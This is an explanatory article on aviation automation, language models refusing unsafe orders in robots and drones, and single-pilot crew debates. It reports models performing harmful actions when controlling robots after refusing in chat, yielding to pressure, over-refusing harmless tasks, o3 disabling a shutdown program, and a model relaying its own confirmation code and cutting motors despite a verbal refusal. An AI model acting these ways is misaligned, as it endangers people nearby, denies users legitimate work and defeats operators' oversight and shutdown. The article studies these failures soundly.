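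On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525, an Airbus A320, locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet over the French Alps. All 150 people aboard died. The descent stayed within the aircraft's envelope protection limits, which restrict how it flies but don't account for the terrain below. A terrain system sounded a warning but could not take control.

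A system like Auto GCAS might have prevented that crash, because height above the ground can be measured. Engineers can often extend the method by adding a sensor or a map and a new rule. A rule against taking off from an occupied runway could use the positions that other aircraft broadcast, though it would miss a lorry without a transmitter. It would also need an exception for an aircraft already moving so fast that stopping would be more dangerous than continuing.

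Each new rule also gives the machine another way to wrongly overrule the crew. The 1,000-foot floor in the drone example has to be suspended for every landing, so the monitor needs a way to distinguish a runway from a motorway. Rules work best for dangers that engineers have foreseen and can measure reliably. A person, or possibly a language model using its own judgement, has to catch orders that are dangerous for other reasons.

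## Whether language models refuse unsafe orders

A language model might catch some of the dangerous orders that automatic limits miss, because it can combine a label, a camera picture and general knowledge. It would have to refuse harmful orders, mistaken orders and orders from people with no authority to give them, and obey the rest.

A model that refuses an unsafe order should also say why. If a controller orders a descent to 3,000 feet over a 5,000-foot mountain, the reply "unable, terrain" lets the controller correct the altitude at once. After a bare refusal, the controller has to guess whether the problem is the altitude, the radio or the aircraft.

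### Four outcomes

A system can be wrong to obey an order or wrong to refuse it. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety test for software agents, counts a refusal as justified if a policy, an approval requirement or a hazard requires it. Refusing a legitimate, safe request without such a reason is over-refusal.

Suppose people give a vehicle 10,000 safe orders and 10 unsafe ones. The table compares two imaginary systems.

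| Outcome | Cautious system | Selective system |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe order refused (right) | 9 | 7 |
| Unsafe order obeyed (wrong) | 1 | 3 |
| Safe order obeyed (right) | 9,500 | 9,990 |
| Safe order refused (wrong) | 500 | 10 |

A test made up only of unsafe orders would favour the cautious system, by 90% to 70%, but it would also give a perfect score to a useless program that refused every order. Fewer than 2% of the cautious system's refusals are justified (9 out of 509), so its users would soon get into the habit of overriding it. On a flight with 38 radio calls, the average in Merlin's Alaska trial, it would wrongly refuse about two.

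The cautious system refuses two more unsafe orders than the selective one, but also 490 more safe ones. It is the better choice only if obeying an unsafe order does at least 245 times as much harm as refusing a safe one, and if people keep taking its refusals seriously.

### When disobedience is justified

The same trade-off applies to a single order. Let p be the probability that the order is unsafe, H the harm of obeying it if it is, and C the cost of refusing it if it is not. Refusing is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

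p > C ÷ (C + H)

If obeying a bad order would be 99 times as harmful as refusing a good one, the system should refuse whenever it estimates more than a 1% chance that the order is bad. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, it should refuse only when the order is more likely bad than good. Refusing a sudden order to dive because it looks reckless could be as deadly as obeying a bad order if the dive is meant to avoid another aircraft.

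Pilots now have clear instructions to follow their collision-avoidance device, TCAS, when it conflicts with a controller's order. In July 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, the crew of a Russian airliner followed a controller's order to descend while their TCAS was instructing them to climb. They collided with a cargo jet whose own TCAS had instructed it to descend, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

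Alt (2026) notes in *SayDo* that the view that machines should sometimes reject orders is well established in robotics. In 2015, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz proposed that before obeying, a robot should check whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is able to, whether now is the right time, whether the speaker's role obliges it to obey, and whether the action is permissible. In their demonstration, a small robot refused to walk off the edge of a table, saying it was unsafe. It walked after the person promised to catch it, which was a good reason to change its answer because the promise dealt with the danger the robot had named.

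In 2017, Smitha Milli and colleagues analysed mathematically whether robots should always obey orders. A robot that always obeys can do no better than the person giving the orders, because it carries out their mistakes too. A robot that works out what the person wants can do better by ignoring those mistakes. However, it can do worse than the obedient robot if its model of what the person cares about leaves something out. For example, an aircraft whose model included fuel and time but not medical emergencies might reject an order to divert for a sick passenger.

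### Early tests in simulated homes

Most of the early tests of refusal in robots took place in simulated homes. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) gave nine language-model agents household tasks to plan. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that there were 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous. Some of the hazardous tasks stated the danger outright. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) gives the example of an order to put bread on the stove and turn it on. Others were worded more abstractly, so the agent had to infer the danger.

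The best of the nine agents rejected only 10% of the hazardous tasks, and five agents rejected none. The agents failed to complete some of the tasks they accepted, but not necessarily out of caution. An agent may try to start a fire and fail because it cannot find the stove, so the benchmark scores rejection and completion separately.

In a later run in *SafeMind* (2025), wording affected how often an agent using GPT-4o refused hazardous tasks. It rejected 37% of those described in detail but only 13% of those described abstractly. It finished 42% of longer jobs safely and 8% unsafely, and left the other half incomplete. These models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

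Google DeepMind named its ASIMOV benchmarks after Isaac Asimov, whose 1942 story "Runaround" set out three laws for robots. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which introduced the first version, describes the second law as requiring a robot to obey people unless this conflicts with the first, which forbids it to harm them or let them come to harm. The benchmark tests judgement more than obedience because, according to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a model's score is how often it agrees with people about whether something is safe.

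For the second version, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, turned American hospital injury reports into 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in 92% of the written scenarios on average. They were less good at predicting whether a proposed action would raise or lower the risk, with a best score of 74%.

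In a third part of the test, the model had to act within a robot's stated physical limits. For example, given a robot that could lift no more than 20 kilograms, it had to point out the objects in a picture that the robot could safely lift. Even the best model broke the stated limit in 38.6% of these tests. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but later tests have also found models that know about a danger and fail to act on that knowledge.

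Google DeepMind (2026) announced a third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. According to Forkast, it measures whether an agent refuses to issue unsafe commands and asks a person for help when uncertain. These tasks are much closer to the job of an AI system on a flight deck.

### Refusing in words but obeying in action

Two studies from late 2026 compared how the same models respond in conversation with how they act when controlling a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) gave seven leading models five harmful tasks. One was to stab a baby doll. The others, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a screwdriver into a toaster, sounded routine but were dangerous because of the objects involved. The table shows how often the models refused on safety grounds in text and in simulation.

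| How the model took part | Refusals |
|---|---|
| A user asked for step-by-step instructions | 73% |
| The model believed it controlled a robot and described its plan | 84% |
| The model wrote a program for the robot | 25% |
| The model saw camera images and moved the grippers | 19% |
| The same, with a list naming the objects | 18% |

Naming the objects for the models made no real difference, so trouble recognizing them by sight cannot explain the whole drop in refusals. The models refused to put the can on the burner in 51 of 70 attempts when they only had to describe a plan, but never refused when they controlled the grippers and had the same list of objects.

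The researchers repeated the test with six of the models on a real two-armed robot. The models refused in 18% of the 612 trials in which they controlled the grippers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every request in text, refused none on the robot. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on containers of bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 trials, but tried to pour the two chemicals together in 18 of those 21.

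Each task had only one wording, and the study reports no matching safe tasks, so it measures how often models wrongly obey unsafe orders but not how often they wrongly refuse safe ones. Alt measured both, using eleven laboratory and household tasks in which the order sounded harmless but something in the scene made it dangerous. In one task, the model was told to put anything that needed to stay cold in the fridge, but one of the items was a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge was for chemicals. The model had to notice the danger in each task from a label, a record or the layout of the scene.

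Together, six models carried out 14% of dangerous orders when answering a question in chat and 47% when controlling a simulated robot arm. The increase came from three open-weight models, which anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%. The three closed models showed no measurable increase. In 73% of all unsafe runs, the model had pointed out the hazard before going ahead.

Alt also ran versions with a safe way to do the job and versions with no hazard. The table gives the results when the models controlled a robot step by step.

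| Model | Acted unsafely though a safe way existed | Found the safe way | Declined or asked | Left a harmless task undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66% | 23% | 11% | 9–12% |
| Kimi K3 | 42% | 34% | 24% | 9–12% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 38% | 31% | 31% | 9–12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 3% | 53% | 44% | 9–12% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 16% | 84% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 16% | 84% | 28% |

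The two GPT models refused dangerous orders far more often than the other models, but they also left harmless tasks unfinished most often. They often stopped to ask where to dispose of a harmless liquid. More than a third of the unfinished tasks followed a failed movement by the simulated robot, so some were not refusals.

When a model refused, a scripted operator pressed it up to three times without adding any information about the hazard. The two GPT models never gave in. Claude Fable 5.2 obeyed the original dangerous order in only 2 of 220 runs with a robot, but gave in under pressure in another 54. Most models that gave in did so after the first reassurance, such as being told that the fridge was fine. These reassurances did nothing to reduce the danger, unlike the promise to catch Briggs and Scheutz's robot. Alt suggests requiring an override to acknowledge the specific hazard, which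 would at least show that the person knew about it.

The closed models' good results may not carry over to other robots. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a test on a physical arm in which GPT-6 Astra, one of the two most cautious models in Alt's study, produced the harmful outcome in all five tasks, each tried once. The models in Alt's study chose ready-made actions such as "pick" and "pour", which may have made the purpose of each step clearer than steering a gripper does. Crafted inputs have also made robots controlled by language models accept harmful orders.

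Learned controllers that turn images and text directly into movement are trained mainly on completed tasks, so their training data contain few examples of refusal. *HazardArena* (2026) pairs safe and unsafe versions of the same scene and can generate such examples for training. In these, the robot begins the harmless part of a task, approaches the work area, and then returns to its resting position without doing the dangerous part.

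### A fence and a false order on a real drone

*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* reports an August 2026 test flight that compared a fixed rule with a language model's own judgement on a real quadcopter. Each of the model's commands went to a server before it could reach the autopilot. The server checked the command against limits on height and speed and against a fence, a boundary set in software. The quadcopter flew inside a 20-foot net cage, and a safety pilot could override everything else by radio.

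While the quadcopter was in the air, the server rejected a command to fly to a target 30 metres beyond the fence, and the aircraft held its position and landed normally. In a separate test, the model received a false order to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs. The model itself refused within ten seconds, and the motors never started.

Each of these was a single run, so either protection could have a failure rate of up to 95%. During filming the next day, the fence also blocked a command that nobody had planned as a test, and the model recovered in its next reply. The researchers describe their real flights as demonstrations and do not calculate success rates from them.

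In simulations, the researchers gave eleven model configurations an ordinary-sounding request to fly 50 kilometres north, far beyond the fence. The models declined in 48 of 110 runs, so their judgement alone would have stopped fewer than half of the flights. In the other 62 runs they tried to go, and the server blocked every attempt. That implies a failure rate below about 5% for the fence on this kind of order.

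The models did better with the false order, which was more obviously suspicious. Only Grok 4.20 with its reasoning switched off obeyed it, cutting the motors in all ten runs. The same model with reasoning switched on refused all ten times, though this comparison covers only one model and one order.

The server required a confirmation code before cutting the motors, but it sent the code to the same model that had requested the command, and the model sent it back. The researchers concluded that confirmation should come through a channel the model cannot write to. The limits on height, speed and position held throughout because they did not rely on the model to comply.

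These models were also reasonably useful. On the six ordinary missions in the simulator, they succeeded in 76% to 100% of runs with one type of autopilot and 60% to 100% with the other. Many of the failures came from flying errors, such as sending the next command before the drone had arrived, rather than from refusals.

These tests of refusal used written scenarios, simulated rooms, robot arms and a small drone, but no crewed vehicle. Despite its name, PilotBench did not test whether models refuse a pilot's orders. Alt's tasks leave out uncertain hazards and people who are entitled to accept a risk to themselves. Captains face both when they decide, for example, whether to land in a strong crosswind with little fuel left.

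### Refusing to stop

A system that is good at refusing orders might also refuse a legitimate order to stop. In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave language models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade instructed it to allow the shutdown, it still disabled the program in 7 of 100. Palisade later reported similar behaviour from a language model controlling a robot dog.

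The model's training may have rewarded finished work so strongly that it treated the shutdown as another obstacle, without any aim of preserving itself. The reason matters for how developers fix the problem, but much less for the safety of people near a machine that will not stop.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed when a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has an 80% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 20 units of harm. The expected benefit is 4 units if it goes ahead regardless, but 8 if it lets a person with perfect judgement stop the plan when it would do harm.

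The advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If the person judges wrongly 20% of the time, the expected benefit is 5.6, so the robot still gains by leaving the switch alone. At 40%, the benefit falls to 3.2, and the robot calculates that it would do better to ignore the person. An overconfident robot could reach that conclusion about a competent operator, so it is risky to let the robot's own estimate decide whether the switch works.

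A slow ground robot should almost always obey an order to stop, because obeying a mistaken one usually does little harm. "Stop" is more complicated in the air, where it could mean hover, land, return to base or cut the motors. The drone server does not require confirmation for emergency orders to land or return, because any delay could be dangerous, but it now requires confirmation before cutting the motors. The researchers added this check after a simulated run in which GPT-5.2 refused every part of the false order in words, but then used the emergency stop to cut the motors.

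The safest stop control does not rely on the model. On two of the real drones, the safety pilot deliberately cut the motors in flight with a radio switch that bypassed both the language model and the server, and the aircraft fell inside the cage. Such a fall is acceptable for a small drone in a cage, but with passengers aboard, the switch would have to hand the controls to something that can still land the aircraft, such as a pilot or a conventional autopilot.

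## What human crews do that automation does not

Handing the controls back to a pilot makes passengers safer only if the pilot does better than the software would have. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a 2019 NASA study, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues note that human error plays a part in up to 80% of aviation accidents, and that people have used this figure to justify plans to reduce or remove the human role.

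### What the 80% figure leaves out

The percentage of accidents attributed to human error depends on which accidents and which people are counted. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, cites crew error in over 60% of fatal accidents to large aircraft. A Boeing text reposted in SmartCockpit's *The Role Of Human Factors In Improving Safety* reports human error in more than 70% of accidents that destroyed the aircraft, and mentions maintenance staff and air traffic controllers as well as pilots. Most accidents also have several causes. The Lion Air 737 MAX crash involved a workshop's mistake, but better software would have prevented it.

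More seriously, the figure covers only flights that ended in an accident. Holbrook (2019) points out in his slides, *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, that aviation collects large volumes of data on failures and errors, and that the available data affect how people think about solutions. If a pilot notices a wrong altitude setting and corrects it, the flight lands normally and the correction does not appear in any accident database.

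The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a North American pilots' union, has tried to estimate how often pilots step in to keep a flight safe, which accident data don't show. According to ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), pilots manage a malfunction on 20% of normal flights, and from 2007 to 2016 the world's jets made about 629,000 successful flights for every accident. The union calculates that pilots intervene more than 157,000 times for each accident to which human error contributes, a figure that follows if human error contributes to 80% of accidents.

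This calculation treats every malfunction as a threat to the aircraft, which is too generous to pilots, because many malfunctions are minor. But the same numbers can be used to set a standard for a pilotless airliner. A million flights would include about 1.3 accidents involving human error and 200,000 flights with a malfunction. Automation that made none of the human errors would still cause more accidents overall if it lost just one more aircraft than human pilots do in every 157,000 malfunctions.

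### Trouble on ordinary flights

The 20% figure comes from observers who ride in the cockpit on ordinary airline flights and note what goes wrong. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a working group of American regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, uses these observations. It also reports that almost 60% of flights had bad weather and only one in ten went exactly as the crew had originally programmed it.

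Malfunctions occurred in over half of the major incidents the group reviewed but only 15% of the accidents. The group believes the crews in those incidents kept a malfunction from becoming an accident. Some of the malfunctions had no suitable checklist. In 2003, for example, a missile hit a DHL cargo aircraft leaving Baghdad and destroyed the hydraulics that worked its controls. The crew learned to steer with engine power alone and landed.

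Human skill and automatic protection can also work together. In 2009, a US Airways A320 lost power in both engines after hitting birds. The captain chose to land on the Hudson River, the aircraft's stall protection helped him during the descent, and everyone on board survived.

Some of the group's evidence counts against pilots. They made errors in flying by hand in over 60% of the accidents, and trusted the automation too much in about a quarter. When an approach became unstable, for instance because the aircraft was too fast or too high, crews continued to a landing 97% of the time. About one in ten of these landings exceeded some limit, for example by touching down slightly too far along the runway. Software could follow a rule to abandon unstable approaches far more consistently than crews do.

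These observations show how often pilots handle problems, but not how many crashes they prevent. Researchers can better estimate that by removing a pilot and observing what happens.

### One pilot fewer in a simulator

NASA and the FAA compared three crew arrangements in a Boeing 737-800 simulator, using 36 airline pilots in 18 two-person crews. The pilots flew from Denver to Albuquerque with storms along the route and a live controller on the radio. On some flights both pilots worked throughout, and on others one pilot flew alone. On "reduced crew" flights, one pilot rested, unable to see or hear the cockpit, until the other needed help.

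The researchers added six kinds of failure, including a fuel leak, false airspeed readings and a rudder control that moved by itself. The cockpit had no new automation to replace the missing pilot, so the study measured what is lost when a smaller crew flies with today's cockpit. The loss might be smaller in a redesigned cockpit.

Kramer and colleagues describe a failure in which the shaft driving the left generator broke. This set off a confusing set of warnings and could disconnect the autopilot. The most important checklist was the one for disconnecting the damaged drive before it could start an engine fire. As the remaining generator struggled to power the aircraft, the air-conditioning units that kept the cabin pressurised could also switch off, and the pilots had to keep resetting them.

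| Generator failure | Two pilots | One pilot resting at first | One pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Started with the right checklist | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Completed the right checklist before landing | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Cabin lost pressure | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Average safety rating by the pilot flying (1 is best, 7 worst) | 1.75 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Landed safely | 6 | 6 | 6 |

One pilot working alone was so busy flying, talking to controllers and dealing with the electrical faults that he ran no checklist. None of the three lone pilots whose cabins lost pressure put on an oxygen mask. Some participants said that in a real aircraft they would have felt their ears pop and acted sooner.

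The differences between the crews could partly be due to chance. If crew size made no difference, the two-pilot crews would still have made at least three of the five correct first choices about 18% of the time. Six safe landings by lone pilots are also weak evidence that they land safely, since their true failure rate could be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence.

Average workload was 67 out of 100 for lone pilots, compared with 42 and 47 for the two kinds of crew. This difference was not statistically significant for the generator failure, but it was significant across the failures combined, according to *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018), a summary of the whole study. Pilots who became overloaded dropped tasks and made mistakes. Every type of crew made errors, and lone pilots made more than reduced crews did.

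A second pilot did not guarantee a correct diagnosis either, as two of the six full crews never ran the right checklist. Kramer and colleagues suggest displays that identify the failed part and bring up the checklists in order of importance, which would help full crews as well as single pilots.

### EASA's study of sleeping pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a less drastic change called extended minimum-crew operations. Two pilots would still handle take-off and landing, but during the cruise one would sleep while the other flew alone. Long flights now often carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns resting, and the change would reduce the number needed.

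European guidance already lets one of two pilots nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. A new proposal would let one pilot fly alone for about two and a half hours. EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace centres to assess whether this would be as safe as flying with two pilots on duty. Their conclusions appear in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025).

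In one simulator experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while only one pilot was on duty, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. In another, a lone pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose an unsuitable airport, and the crew corrected the choice only after the resting pilot returned. Healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet visits, which is less than the planned time alone on duty.

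A loss of cabin pressure would be much more dangerous. At 35,000 feet, people may be able to act sensibly for only 15 to 30 seconds. The resting pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask within that time.

In a more favourable result, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting. But the fire started after that pilot had woken and returned to the cockpit, so the test did not cover the most difficult case, a fire that starts while one pilot is still resting.

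Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that the arrangement was as safe as a normal two-pilot crew, though they did not show that it was dangerous. The manufacturers had not disclosed the details of their planned support systems, so the researchers could not judge how well these would compensate for the absent pilot.

In June 2025, AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that EASA had paused the work and wanted more research and new technology before going further. EASA had already indicated in January that the cockpit would have to change. AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single-pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) also attributed the pause to union opposition and said Airbus was expected to continue its own research. EASA does not appear to have resumed the effort.

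### Detecting an incapacitated pilot

If a pilot flying alone faints, falls asleep or becomes confused, the aircraft has to detect this without a colleague's help. People are not especially fast at noticing incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues cite a 1971 study in which pilots simulated subtle incapacitation and their colleagues took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, with an average of 90 seconds.

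The researchers want an automatic detector to perform at least as well, and they found no single instrument that could recognise every kind of incapacitation. Cameras can measure how long a pilot's eyes stay closed, but sunglasses and poor light may interfere. Software can look for illogical commands, but a healthy pilot may give no commands for long periods while cruising. A button that the pilot must press regularly, as on some trains, would detect a pilot who had passed out but could miss one who was confused.

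DARWIN, a European research project led by Honeywell, has worked on a monitor of the pilot's condition and workload as part of a digital assistant for smaller crews. No published figures appear to exist for how often the monitor misses an incapacitated pilot or raises a false alarm.

False alarms matter because sudden incapacitation is rare. Rutten and colleagues put its probability at about one in a million for airline pilots aged 55 to 65, but don't say over what period. If that is the rate per flight hour, a monitor with one false alarm every 1,000 flight hours would give 1,000 false alarms for each real case. Each one could wake a resting pilot, and crews might start to ignore them.

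On the same assumption, an airliner with only one pilot aboard would lose its pilot once in a million hours. To keep the resulting crashes below one in a billion hours, the detector and the automatic landing system together could fail in no more than one case in 1,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure, which is far more practical than billions of flight hours.

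### How long it takes to regain control

A person who has been watching a machine usually responds to a problem more slowly than one who has been operating it, because the watcher has to notice the problem, work out what the machine was doing, and then find the right response. This is a growing concern because airline pilots now spend most of their time monitoring, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). The *Flight Path Monitoring Guide* lists a lack of feedback among the reasons that monitoring lapses. A pilot who stops checking the instruments for ten minutes usually sees no harm come of it, and so learns nothing from the lapse.

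| What people had to do | Measured time |
|---|---|
| Take back a simulated car without urgency | 1.9 to 25.7 seconds |
| Steady the steering after taking back a simulated car | About 35 to 40 seconds |
| Start a checklist after the generator failure, with two pilots or one on duty | About 100 seconds on average |
| Start the same checklist when one of two pilots was resting | 241 seconds on average |
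| Recover fully from waking up | Up to 35 minutes |

The first driving result comes from a 2017 study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, and the second from a 2014 study by Natasha Merat and colleagues. At 70 miles per hour, the slowest driver in the first study would have travelled about 800 metres before taking control.

The 241 seconds for reduced crews includes two minutes during which the experimenters kept the resting pilot, the captain, out of the cockpit. All but one of these crews delayed the checklist until he was back. He had only been pretending to rest, so a pilot who had really been asleep could well have taken longer. The 35-minute figure comes from earlier research on waking, and the EASA study's own experiment did not detect an effect on performance. In another of its experiments, most pilots found it hard to keep to a fixed recovery period, especially when the captain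 was the one waking.

Pilots can have very little time to take over when automation disconnects. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 flying over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying raised the nose too far and the aircraft stalled. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew did not recover from the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people aboard.

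Both sides of the debate can cite this accident. The automation stopped flying the aircraft when its sensors failed, just as the crew most needed help. The two trained pilots at the controls then failed to fly it, although it was still flyable.

### Unions, developers and regulators

Pilots' unions want at least two pilots in every airliner cockpit throughout the flight. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, told the assembly of the UN's aviation agency that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer but cannot make up for removing one of the pilots. The unions' best evidence concerns the loss of cross-checking, since a person checking their own work can easily repeat a mistake. The unions also have jobs to protect, but that does not make the simulator results less relevant. A union statement reprinted in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds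 for now* acknowledged that EASA's finding was "not a final verdict".

Developers reply that a second pilot is not always alert. Many pilots surveyed for the European study said they had fallen asleep on duty or seen a colleague do so. Planned sleep might be safer than accidental sleep, and some pilots in the NASA study thought it could help with fatigue. Two pilots can also be incapacitated by the same cause, as happened on Payne Stewart's Learjet. When only one pilot is aboard, a heart attack can cause a crash, which automation such as Garmin's Autoland might prevent.

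Cost is another motive. *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, by Matessa, Strybel and colleagues, argues that a properly designed system could save money without reducing safety, with advanced automation or ground staff assisting the remaining pilot. Airliners once also carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer, and technology replaced all three. That precedent is encouraging for developers, but a single pilot would have nobody else in the cockpit to check their work, as the two pilots left after the flight engineer's removal still do. *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2021), from the British aerospace research body ATI, quotes a NASA director who asked whether one pilot was only a stepping stone to none.

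Regulators have so far kept the two-pilot rule for airliners and asked for evidence that any replacement is as safe. A clean landing record would not be enough evidence. In NASA's generator test, every crew landed, but smaller crews had more trouble on the way.

ALPA, a pilots' union, says that polls, including its own, show public disapproval of flying with one pilot or a reduced crew. A union's poll is weak evidence of what people would do if single-pilot flights were cheaper or had a good record. Passengers already ride in driverless taxis, but a taxi can stop and let them out, which an aircraft in flight can't do.

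### Cargo and small aircraft

The case for two pilots applies almost fully to large cargo aircraft. A lone pilot can misread a warning or choose the wrong airport on a cargo flight too, and a crash can kill people on the ground. The risk is greater in one respect, because many cargo flights have no cabin crew to check on the pilot. The main difference is that fewer people are aboard, so a regulator could reasonably accept a higher risk on routes over unpopulated land or sea.

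Unions have another reason to resist an exception for cargo. *Single-pilot airline operations*, a 2022 paper by Harris, describes American interest in single-pilot cargo aircraft supported by computers and remote pilots. Harris expects that changing the law to allow these cargo aircraft would clear the way for large single-pilot passenger aircraft.

The argument is much weaker for small aircraft that already fly with one pilot. European rules require two pilots for commercial flights in any jet or any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, but allow one in some turboprops. A pilot flying a Cessna Caravan alone has no colleague to check a decision or take over after a heart attack, so automation that helps with either would add protection without removing any.

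Flying the Caravan with no one in the cockpit is a different matter, because pilots who fly alone also do work that goes unrecorded. In Merlin's Alaska trial, the crew prevented one bad landing because they could see the aircraft drifting, which a pilot flying alone could also have seen.
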